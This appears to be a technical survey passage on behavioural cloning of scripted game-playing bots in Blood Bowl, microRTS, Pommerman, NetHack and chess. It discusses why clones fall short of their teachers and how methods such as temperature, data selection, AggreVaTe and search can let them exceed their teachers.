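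Some direct evidence supports the first. Pezzotti describes the clone as having "poor generalization", and its predictions on the validation data did not improve after the twelfth epoch. Further training apparently taught it details of the training games that did not carry over to others. This *overfitting* is a natural result of having so few games. The 400,000 decisions are far from independent, because successive positions in a game are almost identical. If Pezzotti divided the data by decision rather than by game, even the validation results would be too favourable.

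The bound $\ln(M/\delta)/N$ on how often a clone departs from a deterministic teacher gives an idea of how small the dataset is. With $N = 200$ recorded games and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), it guarantees that the clone departs from the script in at most a tenth of games only if the student chooses among no more than about $M = 24$ million policies. Just 25 yes-or-no settings produce more policies than that, and a neural network has far more settings. The network may still learn well from 200 games, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

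Compounding error is also plausible in a game with 1,000 decisions a side. A badly chosen block can end the turn with the ball unprotected, in a position that the script would rarely have reached. But most of the clone's departures from the script must have done little harm, perhaps because many actions in a turn are interchangeable and each new turn offers a chance to recover. If any departure lost the game, as in the most pessimistic version of the theory, the clone could make only about one wrong decision in 3,300 and still score 0.37. A network trained on 200 games is very unlikely to be that accurate.

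The games against the random player do not distinguish between the two explanations. The clone scored fewer touchdowns than the script did in these games, even though its opponent hardly resisted. However, a random opponent creates positions that never occur when the script plays itself.

Pezzotti also plotted the network's internal representations of positions from 20 games against the script, placing similar representations close together. The clone's positions formed groups according to the type of action it chose. After reinforcement learning, the positions were arranged by how promising they were. He concludes that the clone remembers states and attaches actions to them, without recognising which positions are good. The clone's grouping is weak evidence of overfitting, because cloning only trains a network to predict actions, and a clone that generalised perfectly might group positions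 in the same way.

A more decisive test, which the paper doesn't report, would have taken little effort. Pezzotti could have run the script on positions from the clone's own games, measured how often the two disagreed, and compared that with their disagreement rate in new games played by the script. Similar rates would have pointed to poor learning, while a much higher rate in the clone's games would have pointed to distribution shift. The paper doesn't report trying DAgger either. A few rounds of it would have shown whether training on the script's choices in the clone's own positions improved the clone's play.

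### Other clones against their scripted teachers

Few researchers have played a clone against the script it copied. One of the best examples comes from microRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight on a grid. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes cloning Mayari, the script that won the 2021 competition. Goodfriend trained three networks for different map sizes, each on 100 million steps of Mayari playing against itself and two other scripts. The program generated new games throughout training and used each batch of data only twice. That leaves much less room for overfitting than in MimicBot's training, although the games may have been repetitive, because Goodfriend had turned off the game's randomness and two deterministic scripts would always play the same game on the same map.

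The clone scored 0.44 against its teacher, Mayari, in 160 games, 20 on each of eight maps. A perfect copy could plausibly get that score in so few games. But the clone's scores on individual maps ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, and a perfect copy would produce a spread that wide less than 2% of the time. The clone probably matched its teacher on some maps and fell short on others.

The clone's lowest score, 0.20, came on a small map, whereas we would expect the worst results in the longest games if compounding error were the main cause. It scored 0.65 and 0.40 on the two largest maps, where a later version of the bot played games of about 925 and 3,500 steps. The clone may have lost some games on the largest map by exceeding the time limit, since the later version, which used the same type of network, did so in 11% of its games there. This is only a rough test, because there were 20 games per map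 and different networks for different map sizes.

The clone's results against other scripts depended on whether those scripts were in its training data. POLightRush, an attacking script, was one of Mayari's opponents in that data. The clone scored 0.96 against it, while Mayari scored about 0.94 in the 2023 competition. Against POWorkerRush, an attacking script that was not in the data, the clone scored 0.65 and Mayari about 0.81. The clone won none of its games against POWorkerRush on one map and scored only 0.10 on another. It may have copied some of those defeats from Mayari, whose results are consistent with also losing to POWorkerRush on one or two of the eight maps. Still, the contrast suggests that an unfamiliar opponent can cause distribution shift by creating unfamiliar positions, even if the clone makes no mistakes.

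The most precise comparison is from Pommerman, a version of the video game Bomberman in which players try to blow each other up on an 11-by-11 board. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 50,000 games of SimpleAgent, the script supplied with the game. In about 1,000 games between teams of two, the clones won 33.1%, drew 25.1% and lost 41.8%. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored 0.46, about three standard errors below 0.5, so the shortfall is small but probably not due to chance.

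| Clone | Game | Training data | Test games | Score against teacher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezzotti | Blood Bowl | 200 games | 300 | 0.37 | 0.32–0.41 |
| Goodfriend | microRTS | 100 million steps for each of three networks | 160 | 0.44 | 0.36–0.52 |
| Meisheri and colleagues | Pommerman, teams | 50,000 games | about 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.43–0.48 |

The two clones trained on much more data came closer to their teachers, as we would expect if overfitting limited MimicBot's clone. But the games differ in too many other ways, such as Pommerman having only six actions, for us to conclude from this comparison that overfitting was the cause.

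A clone can also copy its teacher's faults. The scripted SimpleAgent tends to step back and forth between two squares when no opponent is in sight. Meisheri and colleagues found that its clone did the same, giving those moves a probability of nearly 1.

Pommerman is also the only one of these games with a published DAgger result. In *Pommerman*, Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) used DAgger to train copies of SimpleAgent for the four-player free-for-all version. A single SimpleAgent wins about 20% of games against three others, rather than 25%, because many games are draws. The copies won at least as often, although the outcome was somewhat sensitive to the training settings. Resnick and colleagues do not report how many games were played, and they did not compare DAgger with ordinary cloning.

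In *Automated Gaming Pommerman*, a brief student report, Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019) describe an ordinary clone that also reached about SimpleAgent's level. They trained it on around 600,000 observations from 600 games, and it was the last player standing in about 25% of its games against three SimpleAgents. They don't say how many games it played. Over 100 games, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of four percentage points, so neither result rules out a modest shortfall, but both suggest that a clone in a simple game can get close to its script without DAgger.

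Other work on cloned scripts does not include a match between the clone and its teacher. *BeClone* (Martin and Jhala, 2021) cloned two microRTS scripts, but only to teach a network to gather resources. The scripts played against an opponent that did nothing, and the paper compared the cloned network with a bot trained by reinforcement learning.

### Clones of human players

Some well-known clones have matched or beaten scripted bots, but they learned from humans. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained a network to play the shooting game Counter-Strike from images of the screen. They first trained it on 95 hours of play collected from public servers, using hand-written rules to infer the players' actions. They then trained it on about three hours of play by one person ranked in the top 10% of players, with every action recorded exactly.

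The table shows results in a mode that rewards players for killing opponents, in which the opponents were the game's built-in bots at medium difficulty:

| Player | Kills per minute | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|
| Clone trained on public games | 2.23 | 1.04 |
| Clone after further training on the strong player | 3.72 | 2.09 |
| Built-in bot, medium difficulty | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| Human in the top 10% | 7.80 | 4.33 |

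The first clone played about as well as the built-in bot, and the second was clearly better. The bot was only an opponent, so neither result shows a clone exceeding its teacher. The second clone made less than half as many kills per minute as a human of the same rank as its final teacher. Part of that gap may be because the network received a small, cropped image and no sound.

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a similar test in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network learned from about 18,000 human games on one map and played against the game's built-in bots. Its win rates against them measure how useful the human examples were, but a clone could beat every bot and still be far weaker than the people it copied.

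## Does more data close the gap?

Cloning theory predicts that more recorded games will steadily shrink the gap between student and teacher, provided the student can represent the teacher's rules and receives the same information. The largest test is in the dungeon game NetHack, for which researchers have recorded 55 billion decisions by a single script.

### NetHack and AutoAscend

In NetHack, the player guides a single character down through about 50 dungeon levels to find an amulet and escape with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, a player whose character dies must start over, and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of keypresses. There are 13 starting roles, such as Monk, Wizard and Tourist, and some are much easier to play than others. A high score usually indicates good play, although some experts deliberately win with as few points as they can. Winning human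 games average about 7 million points.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on the competition that AutoAscend won. No program came close to finishing the game. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, only just above what the game's community considers a beginner's score.

AutoAscend keeps track of the creatures and objects it has encountered, the levels the character has left, and the contents of the character's bag. Its controller can interrupt one of the eleven strategies to run another. It interrupts exploration for combat when a monster appears, and combat for emergency healing. In combat, the bot scores 34 options and takes the one with the highest score. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, write a word that scares off weaker monsters, or wait.

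The rules for food show how the bot's next move can depend on the past. The bot eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If it finds none and becomes hungry, it eats the rations it has collected. If it starts fainting from hunger, it prays, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer, and the screen does not show when that was.

### Three billion decisions

Piterbarg and colleagues trained clones on their dataset of 3.2 billion AutoAscend decisions, using two main types of network. The simpler one was an LSTM, which updates a fixed-size summary of the game after every keypress. The other added a transformer, which can compare the last 64 observations with each other directly, to a summary from an LSTM trained earlier. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics card and then played 1,024 new games. The scores are averages over six training runs:

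| Player | Strategy labels in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 658 | 403 |
| LSTM | yes | 931 | 614 |
| Transformer with LSTM | no | 1,318 | 914 |
| Transformer with LSTM | yes | 1,151 | 731 |
| AutoAscend | – | 8,556 | 4,918 |

The best clone averaged 15% of its teacher's score. The clones rarely left the first dungeon level. The best run of each type survived 5,400 to 7,600 turns on average, compared with 19,600 for the teacher.

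A network trained with the strategy labels first predicts which of the bot's strategies is in control, then chooses the key with output layers reserved for that strategy. This improved the LSTM's score by about 40%. An LSTM with larger output layers but no labels did no better than the original, so the extra layers were not the reason for the improvement. But the labels made the transformer worse. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that labels help a network that has not yet fitted its training data well and hurt one that already fits the data too closely.

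The labels also exist only during training. When the clone plays, it still has to infer the strategy from the same screens, so the labels cannot supply information that the screens lack.

Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 100,000 games. The mean score rose more and more slowly and flattened at around 1,000 points. A transformer with about twice as many parameters did worse than the smaller one. They conclude that more data and larger networks will not be enough to match the bot. But every network had the same 48 hours of training, so a larger dataset gave it more varied games but no more training time.

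### Fifty-five billion decisions

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) increased the data, network size and amount of training together. They ran AutoAscend to collect about 55 billion decisions from roughly 1.7 million games. They then trained transformers of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters, with a range of computing budgets, and found the best model size for each budget.

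The prediction loss of the best network fell smoothly as the budget $C$ grew, following a power law plus a constant. For the mean score, they fitted the inverse of such a curve:

$$R(C)=\frac{1}{a\,C^{-\gamma}+b}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers estimated from the results. As the budget grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the score approaches a ceiling of $1/b$.

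Extra computation was best used to increase both the network and the data. As computation $C$ grew, the number of parameters that gave the highest score rose in proportion to $C^{0.51}$, and the number of training decisions in proportion to $C^{0.49}$. With 100 times the computation, the best network would therefore be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times as much data. A different fitting method gave exponents of 0.61 and 0.40, so the exact balance is uncertain. Under either estimate, increasing the data alone is inefficient, which may partly explain why the scores in the earlier experiment flattened.

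Tuyls and colleagues used their curves to choose the network sizes for training runs on 40 and 55 billion decisions, which took five to six and a half days. The clones scored slightly higher than predicted. The best averaged 7,784 points as a human Monk, compared with AutoAscend's 17,274 in that role. The previous best clone, which started from a pre-trained network, had averaged 4,504.

These scores are not comparable with the averages over all roles in the table above. Monks do much better than most characters, probably because they start out skilled at unarmed combat and can survive the early game without finding weapons or armour, as *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) points out. In the recorded games that *Katakomba* (2023) lists by role, the median score is 11,356 for human Monks, 3,133 for human Wizards and 2,555 for human Tourists. A fair comparison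 sets each clone against the bot in the same roles:

| Clone | Roles | Clone's mean | AutoAscend's mean | Clone as a share of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piterbarg and colleagues, transformer | all | 1,318 | 8,556 | 15% |
| Piterbarg and colleagues, transformer | Monk | 1,974 | 17,274 | 11% |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Monk | 7,784 | 17,274 | 45% |

The newer clone closed more than a third of the remaining gap, so the earlier plateau was not a limit on cloning in general. But the newer clone also had a longer memory, more inputs and far more training, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the data.

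The fitted curve still levels off well below AutoAscend's score. That ceiling is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates far beyond the budgets tested and the final clones did better than the curve predicted. But the loss curve for NetHack also has a floor, as we would expect if some of the bot's decisions depend on chance or on facts the network cannot recover.

The same method gave a different result on Atari video games. Tuyls and colleagues trained a teacher for each of eight games by reinforcement learning, then recorded about a billion of its decisions and trained clones of different sizes on them. In seven games, the clones' scores rose to their teacher's mean score and levelled off there. The exception was Space Invaders, for which they did not use enough compute.

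The Atari teachers were much easier to copy than AutoAscend. They were convolutional networks, like their students, and received the same images from the game, so realizability is plausible, at least for large enough students. Atari games are also simpler than NetHack, so the contrast does not prove that realizability made the difference. But the Atari results do show that cloning can recover a teacher's full score in long games, and they are a reason to examine how AutoAscend differs from its students.

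### The teacher's memory

One bit of hidden memory can make a script impossible to copy from single observations. Suppose a character walks along a corridor with three squares, A, B and C. It starts at A and earns a point each time it reaches one end after visiting the other. The script walks it back and forth between A and C. The script stores the direction in one bit, but the screen shows only which square the character is on.

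The recording contains three kinds of example. At A the script always goes right, and at C it always goes left. At B it goes right half the time and left half the time. A clone that receives only the current square will minimise its training loss by giving each direction a probability of 1/2 at B. Half of all decisions are at B, so the average loss cannot fall below

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\approx 0.35$$

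More data will only bring the estimated probability closer to 1/2.

In 200 moves, the script scores 100 points. The clone crosses B only half the time, so it scores 50 on average. If the programmer makes it always take the most probable action, it scores at most one point, because a tiny imbalance in the data determines which way it goes at B, and it shuttles between B and one end for the rest of the game.

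No other policy based only on the current square can do noticeably better than 50. A policy that goes right at B with probability $p$ crosses the corridor, in the long run, in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of its attempts, which is never more than one half. Labelling the clone's own games with the script's actions, as DAgger does, would not help, because the labels at B would still conflict. But a clone that also received the previous square could copy the script perfectly by going right at B after coming from A and left after coming from C.

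AutoAscend's prayer rule works the same way, except that the relevant event is further back. The bot usually makes about 1.4 keypresses per turn, so 500 turns take nearly 700 keypresses. Two identical screens of a fainting character can require different actions because of something that happened hundreds of observations earlier. The bot's record of levels it has left can go back even further.

In experiments, longer memory helped networks predict the bot. Tuyls and colleagues varied how many past steps a network received and found that its loss fell considerably as that number rose to about 4,096, roughly a seventh of a typical game, and only marginally after that. Piterbarg and colleagues found that their transformer scored much lower without the LSTM's running summary, even when it received up to 256 steps.

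With a long enough history, a network could in principle reconstruct most of the bot's memory, but this is harder than in the corridor. The script updates its record using rules its programmers wrote, such as storing the turn number when it prays. The network has to learn which of several thousand past screens matters to the current decision, and its only evidence is the bot's next keypress.

### Inputs the student lacks

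AutoAscend also uses information that many of its clones never received. The software that connects programs to NetHack provides more than the screen, including a list of the items the character is carrying. The bot uses this list to choose weapons and food. The original datasets stored only the screen, so clones trained on them had to infer from other evidence what the character was carrying.

Tuyls and colleagues recorded new games with the inventory included, and the loss fell further. This gap is much easier to close than the gap in memory, because the programmer only has to record and supply everything the script reads.

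The best clones received the inventory and trained on stretches of 8,192 decisions, but still scored less than half as much as AutoAscend. Missing inventory data and a short memory therefore cannot fully explain the gap. The clones may have lacked other information, used their long history poorly, or needed more training.

### Misleading correlations

Extra information can also make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very accurately from the light alone, ignoring pedestrians. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may fail to brake at all.

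To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on several standard tasks, with and without the previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this input was a small number on the screen. In Pong, it improved the clone's predictions on new recordings but lowered its score when it played. Across the tasks, clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

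They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove only about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem". Suppose a script repeats its previous action 95% of the time, as it might when walking down long corridors. A clone that always repeats the previous action will match the script on about 95% of the recorded decisions, but it will never change course when it plays.

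This makes the evidence about memory harder to interpret. Tuyls and colleagues used prediction loss to measure the benefits of longer histories and the inventory, and de Haan's experiments show that extra inputs can reduce the loss without improving play. Lower loss went with higher scores in the NetHack experiments, but that comparison was between networks of different sizes with the same inputs, so it does not show that adding an input improves both.

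Misleading correlations may also explain a result in the earlier NetHack experiments. The transformer's score in play peaked early in training and then declined, even though its loss kept falling. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the decline began after about 200 million decisions, only 6% of the dataset, when the network had not yet seen most of the games and had little opportunity to memorise them. The network also received the previous action as an input. Training it without that input would test whether it had learned to rely on its last keypress.

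de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that suits scripted teachers. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then identify the best subset from the rewards the network earns in play or from the teacher's answers in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

### A teacher that searches

A student may also fall short because it does less computation per decision. Chess is the clearest evidence, because the student can receive nearly all the relevant information while the teacher examines huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on the judgements of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

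The training positions came from 10 million human chess games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and the networks learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs its network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without considering the opponent's replies.

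The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,299 Elo in a tournament between programs, while its teacher reached 2,711. With a gap of 412 points, the network's expected score against its teacher is about 0.09 per game. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size to 270 million added only 40.

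These networks learned a value for every move, so they are not clones in the strict sense. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's chosen move, which is ordinary behaviour cloning. With the same number of training examples, these clones were about 250 points weaker than networks that learned values. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because the best move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives were, and that learning Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap.

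A stronger teacher did not help either. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move, a small network trained on the results solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, compared with 84.0% before. The quality of the teacher's answers apparently did not limit a network of that size.

Search probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The networks received the current position without the earlier moves, so they could not detect when a position was about to occur a third time, which allows a draw. They also sometimes switched between ways of winning because they gave them all nearly the same value. The programmers added rules for both problems, and in some won positions used Stockfish to choose the move.

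Still, in other programs, search has made the same network much stronger. In the same tournament, the self-taught program AlphaZero's network rated 1,777 when it chose moves directly and 2,470 with 400 steps of search per move. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), another network's rating rose from 1,658 to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Later work has produced stronger students that still don't search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero played against itself using search. The student learned to predict how much of the search went to each possible move, as well as who won. Its rating was 2,374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it evaluated each legal move, on a scale that sets the earlier 270-million-parameter network at 2,299. The single-pass version used less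 than a fiftieth of the earlier network's computation per move. Much of the improvement came from a design suited to the geometry of the chessboard.

Ratings from different studies are not directly comparable. *CHSM8* (2026) estimated the ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' three networks at 2,403 to 2,584, based on games against a weakened version of Stockfish. The 136-million-parameter network rated higher than the largest one. Only the gap between a student and a teacher rated against the same opponents is informative.

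A network can also learn to do some of the search internally. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network trained on Stockfish's moves to predict future positions as well as the next move. It was rated about 1,728, compared with 1,075 for a network that only copied the next move. Stockfish was rated 2,689, so most of the gap remained.

Replacing search with a single pass probably loses less in NetHack than in chess. AutoAscend's combat rules compare 34 immediate actions, which takes far less calculation than a chess search, and a network of moderate size could plausibly learn to do the same. AutoAscend's long record of the dungeon is more likely to be an obstacle. Many game scripts likewise have rules that are simple to compute but depend on variables that never appear on the screen. A programmer who controls the script can log those variables and measure how much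 better a student predicts the script's moves when it receives them. If the student improves greatly, giving it the script's own memory code may help more than recording another billion decisions.

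## When can imitation alone beat the teacher?

A perfect clone plays exactly as well as its teacher, so a clone can outplay its teacher only if its deviations help more than they harm. Some clones do outplay their teachers, but only under conditions that a scripted teacher rarely meets.

### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose every state has one right move, and a teacher finds it 70% of the time but otherwise picks a wrong move at random. With enough data, the clone with the lowest training loss gives each move the same probability as the teacher. It makes mistakes as often as the teacher if it samples its moves from these probabilities, but makes none if it always plays the most probable move. The teacher gets through ten decisions without a mistake in only about 3% of games.

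To beat the teacher, the clone needs several examples of the teacher's choices in the same state, or in states similar enough for the network to treat alike. With only one example, it can only copy what the teacher did, even if that was a mistake. If only one wrong move is available, the majority of 5 recorded choices is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 92%.

Programmers control how strongly a network favours its most probable move with a setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$:

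$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

If the clone gives a move a probability of 70%, it plays that move 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. With only one alternative, it plays the move 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that lowering the temperature can make a clone outperform a single noisy teacher, or several teachers who are each skilled in different states. It also proves that a clone at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher if every teacher is equally represented in every state, because the clone's expected reward is the average of theirs.

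The test used human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing the board or being told the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The third did not exceed its teachers.

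The improvement came mostly from a few positions. According to the chess program Stockfish, the low temperature raised the 1000-rated network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its teachers were too alike. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups. This explanation is tentative because there are only three datasets. They also stress that averaging removes errors, and that this is not evidence that a clone can find ideas beyond its teachers.

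A deterministic script might play the right move in 70% of states and the same wrong move every time in each of the others. It is as accurate as the noisy teacher, but the clone can't average out its errors, because in each bad state it sees only the wrong move and learns to play it with probability 1. For example, the hold-at-20 script in Pig always banks its points at 78 against 99.

Always playing the most probable move can also make a clone worse. If the teacher makes the same mistake 60% of the time in some state, the clone will make it every time. A low temperature would ruin the clone in the corridor example too, because the script's choices there only look random.

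### Selecting better games or players

A programmer can also discard some of the teacher's games before training. If only the wins remain, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each action:

$$P(a\mid s,\text{win})=P(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{win}\mid s)}$$

Keeping only the games the teacher won makes actions that often lead to wins more common in the data. If the noisy teacher wins 60% of games after the right move and 40% after a wrong one, filtering raises the share of right moves from 70% to 78%. But a deterministic script always takes the same action in a given position, so filtering leaves that action's share at 100%. In the Pig position, the script holds and still wins one game in seven. Those wins stay in the data, so the clone learns to hold.

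Selection is more useful when the data come from players of different strengths, as in Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. They cloned human players of StarCraft II and tested the clones against a built-in bot. Each game supplied two recordings, one from each side:

| Training data | Recordings | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
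| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players rated above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the best players' games made the clone worse, because the filter removed about 98% of the data. A random tenth of the recordings gave almost the same win rate as all of them, so losing data did little harm until the loss was extreme. The clone did best when it learned from everyone and was then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on a small set of excellent games. Mathieu and colleagues trained only one network for each setting and did not compare the clones with the humans they had learned from, so the results show that selection can improve a clone, but not that the clone surpassed its teachers.

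Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 helped here too, raising the win rate from 84% to 88% for the ordinary clone and from 90% to 95% for the fine-tuned one.

A filter can also select single actions. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained a language model on six board and card games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For each action in each state, they calculated how often the player who took it won the game. Training on actions with a high win rate worked better than training on every action from the won games, which included some poor moves. This method requires games small enough for states to recur, and a teacher that varies its actions.

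*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier web-browsing experiment, InSTA, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on selected, high-quality data outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher.

### Learning what each action leads to

A more direct way to correct a script's systematic mistakes is to try other actions and record the results. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, do this with an algorithm called AggreVaTe:

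1. The student plays a game up to a randomly chosen decision.
2. The student tries an action there, which may be random.
3. The teacher plays the rest of the game, and the program records the result.
4. After many such games, the programmer trains a new student to choose the action with the best expected result, using all the data so far, and returns to step 1.

With AggreVaTe, the student learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the teacher finish the game. In the Pig position, AggreVaTe would train the student to roll, because rolling wins far more often, whereas DAgger would keep training it to hold.

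Ross and Bagnell also give the example of driving near a cliff. A student trained only to minimise disagreements with the teacher might learn to drive straight off the edge, because the teacher's actions become very easy to predict during the fall.

Their guarantee rests on an exact formula for the difference between two policies. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states the student reaches and the actions it takes there, and $\pi^*$ is the teacher, then

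$$J(\text{student})-J(\text{teacher})=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))\big]$$

A student that always takes the action with the highest $Q$ makes every term zero or positive, so it plays at least as well as the teacher. It plays better if it ever reaches a state where the teacher's action is not the best. A real student makes errors, so under the theorem it may fall short by up to $H$ times its average error, measured in lost return.

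The method has two weaknesses. First, it can mislead a student that is much less capable than its teacher. For example, a skilled driver might take a short, narrow road between two cliffs, while the student can drive safely only on a longer road. The short road gives better results when the teacher finishes the journey, so the student learns to take it and falls off. Second, the method undervalues an action that helps only if the player follows it with something the teacher would never do.

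Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, address both problems by sometimes letting the student finish the game. Their algorithm, LOLS, tries every available action at each decision. With probability $\beta$ the teacher plays out the rest, and otherwise the current student does. They prove that

$$\beta\big(J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})\big)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{H}g_t\le H\delta$$

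Here $g_t$ is the most the student could gain by changing only how it makes decision $t$, and $\delta$ is an average learning error, which does not always fall to zero. Since $g_t$ is never negative, a student with a small $\delta$ cannot be much worse than its teacher. If such a student could still gain a lot by changing single decisions, the first term must be negative, which means the student already beats the teacher.

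However, a student that no single change can improve may still be far from optimal. Chang and colleagues also show that the number of updates needed to reach even this point from a poor policy can grow exponentially with $H$.

They tested the algorithm on programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences through a series of decisions. The table shows the percentage of words that the student linked correctly. The weak teacher made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, while the bad teacher always chose arbitrarily:

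| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Teacher or student finishes | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Weak | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the mixture, even arbitrary choices by the teacher lowered the student's accuracy by only about one point. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the idea to language models by running a version of AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds and then switching to reinforcement learning.

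Both algorithms learn from results as well as the teacher's choices, so they go beyond strict imitation. They also need far more play than DAgger, which gets a label from every decision in a game, while AggreVaTe gets only one result per game. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with ordinary imitation and using AggreVaTe only to refine the student.

### Adding search to a clone

A program can also improve on a clone's moves during play, without further training. If it can simulate the game, it can use the clone to suggest promising moves and then look ahead to see where they lead.

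Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested this in Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game designed for AI competitions. The teachers were the 2022 champion, ByteRL, and the runner-up, NeteaseOPD. Both are learned policies, not scripts. For each teacher, Rubin trained a network on games the teacher played against itself to predict the teacher's actions and the winner.

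During play, the program uses the network to draw up plans for a whole turn. It samples cards that the opponent might hold, simulates the opponent's reply to each plan, and estimates the chance of winning from the resulting position. It plays the plan with the highest average estimate, all within 185 milliseconds.

Without search, the clone of the runner-up won 26.8% of games against the champion. With search, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games (95% interval 50.4% to 52.3%). The clone of the champion, also with search, beat its own teacher, winning 60.4% of 500 games.

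But that clone also knew exactly which cards were in the opponent's deck. In separate tests without a time limit, the search program won 59.6% of games with this knowledge and 50.5% when it assumed that every available card was equally likely, so the knowledge may account for much of the clone's advantage. The program also used several times the competition's memory limit, and Rubin tested only the battles, with decks that the champion had chosen for both sides.

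Search also helped in StarCraft II, although this evidence does not include a match against the teacher. Mathieu and colleagues added search to a cloned policy and raised its rating from 1425 to 1578, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.71 against the version without search. When they instead tried to train the policy on the search results, it ended up choosing only a few actions whose value it overestimated.

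The search would work just as well with a clone of a script. It needs a fast simulator and a reasonable estimate of who is winning, and the script's games can supply training data for that estimate. Blood Bowl would be hard to search because a single turn involves dozens of decisions and many dice rolls.

### A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Replacing the script with a stronger teacher may not improve the clone. Recent experiments with language models show that a stronger teacher can produce a worse one.

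Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, collected 8,100 successful attempts by each of four models at the same computer tasks, which they carried out by typing commands. They trained two students on each set, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Smaller student | Larger student |
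|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

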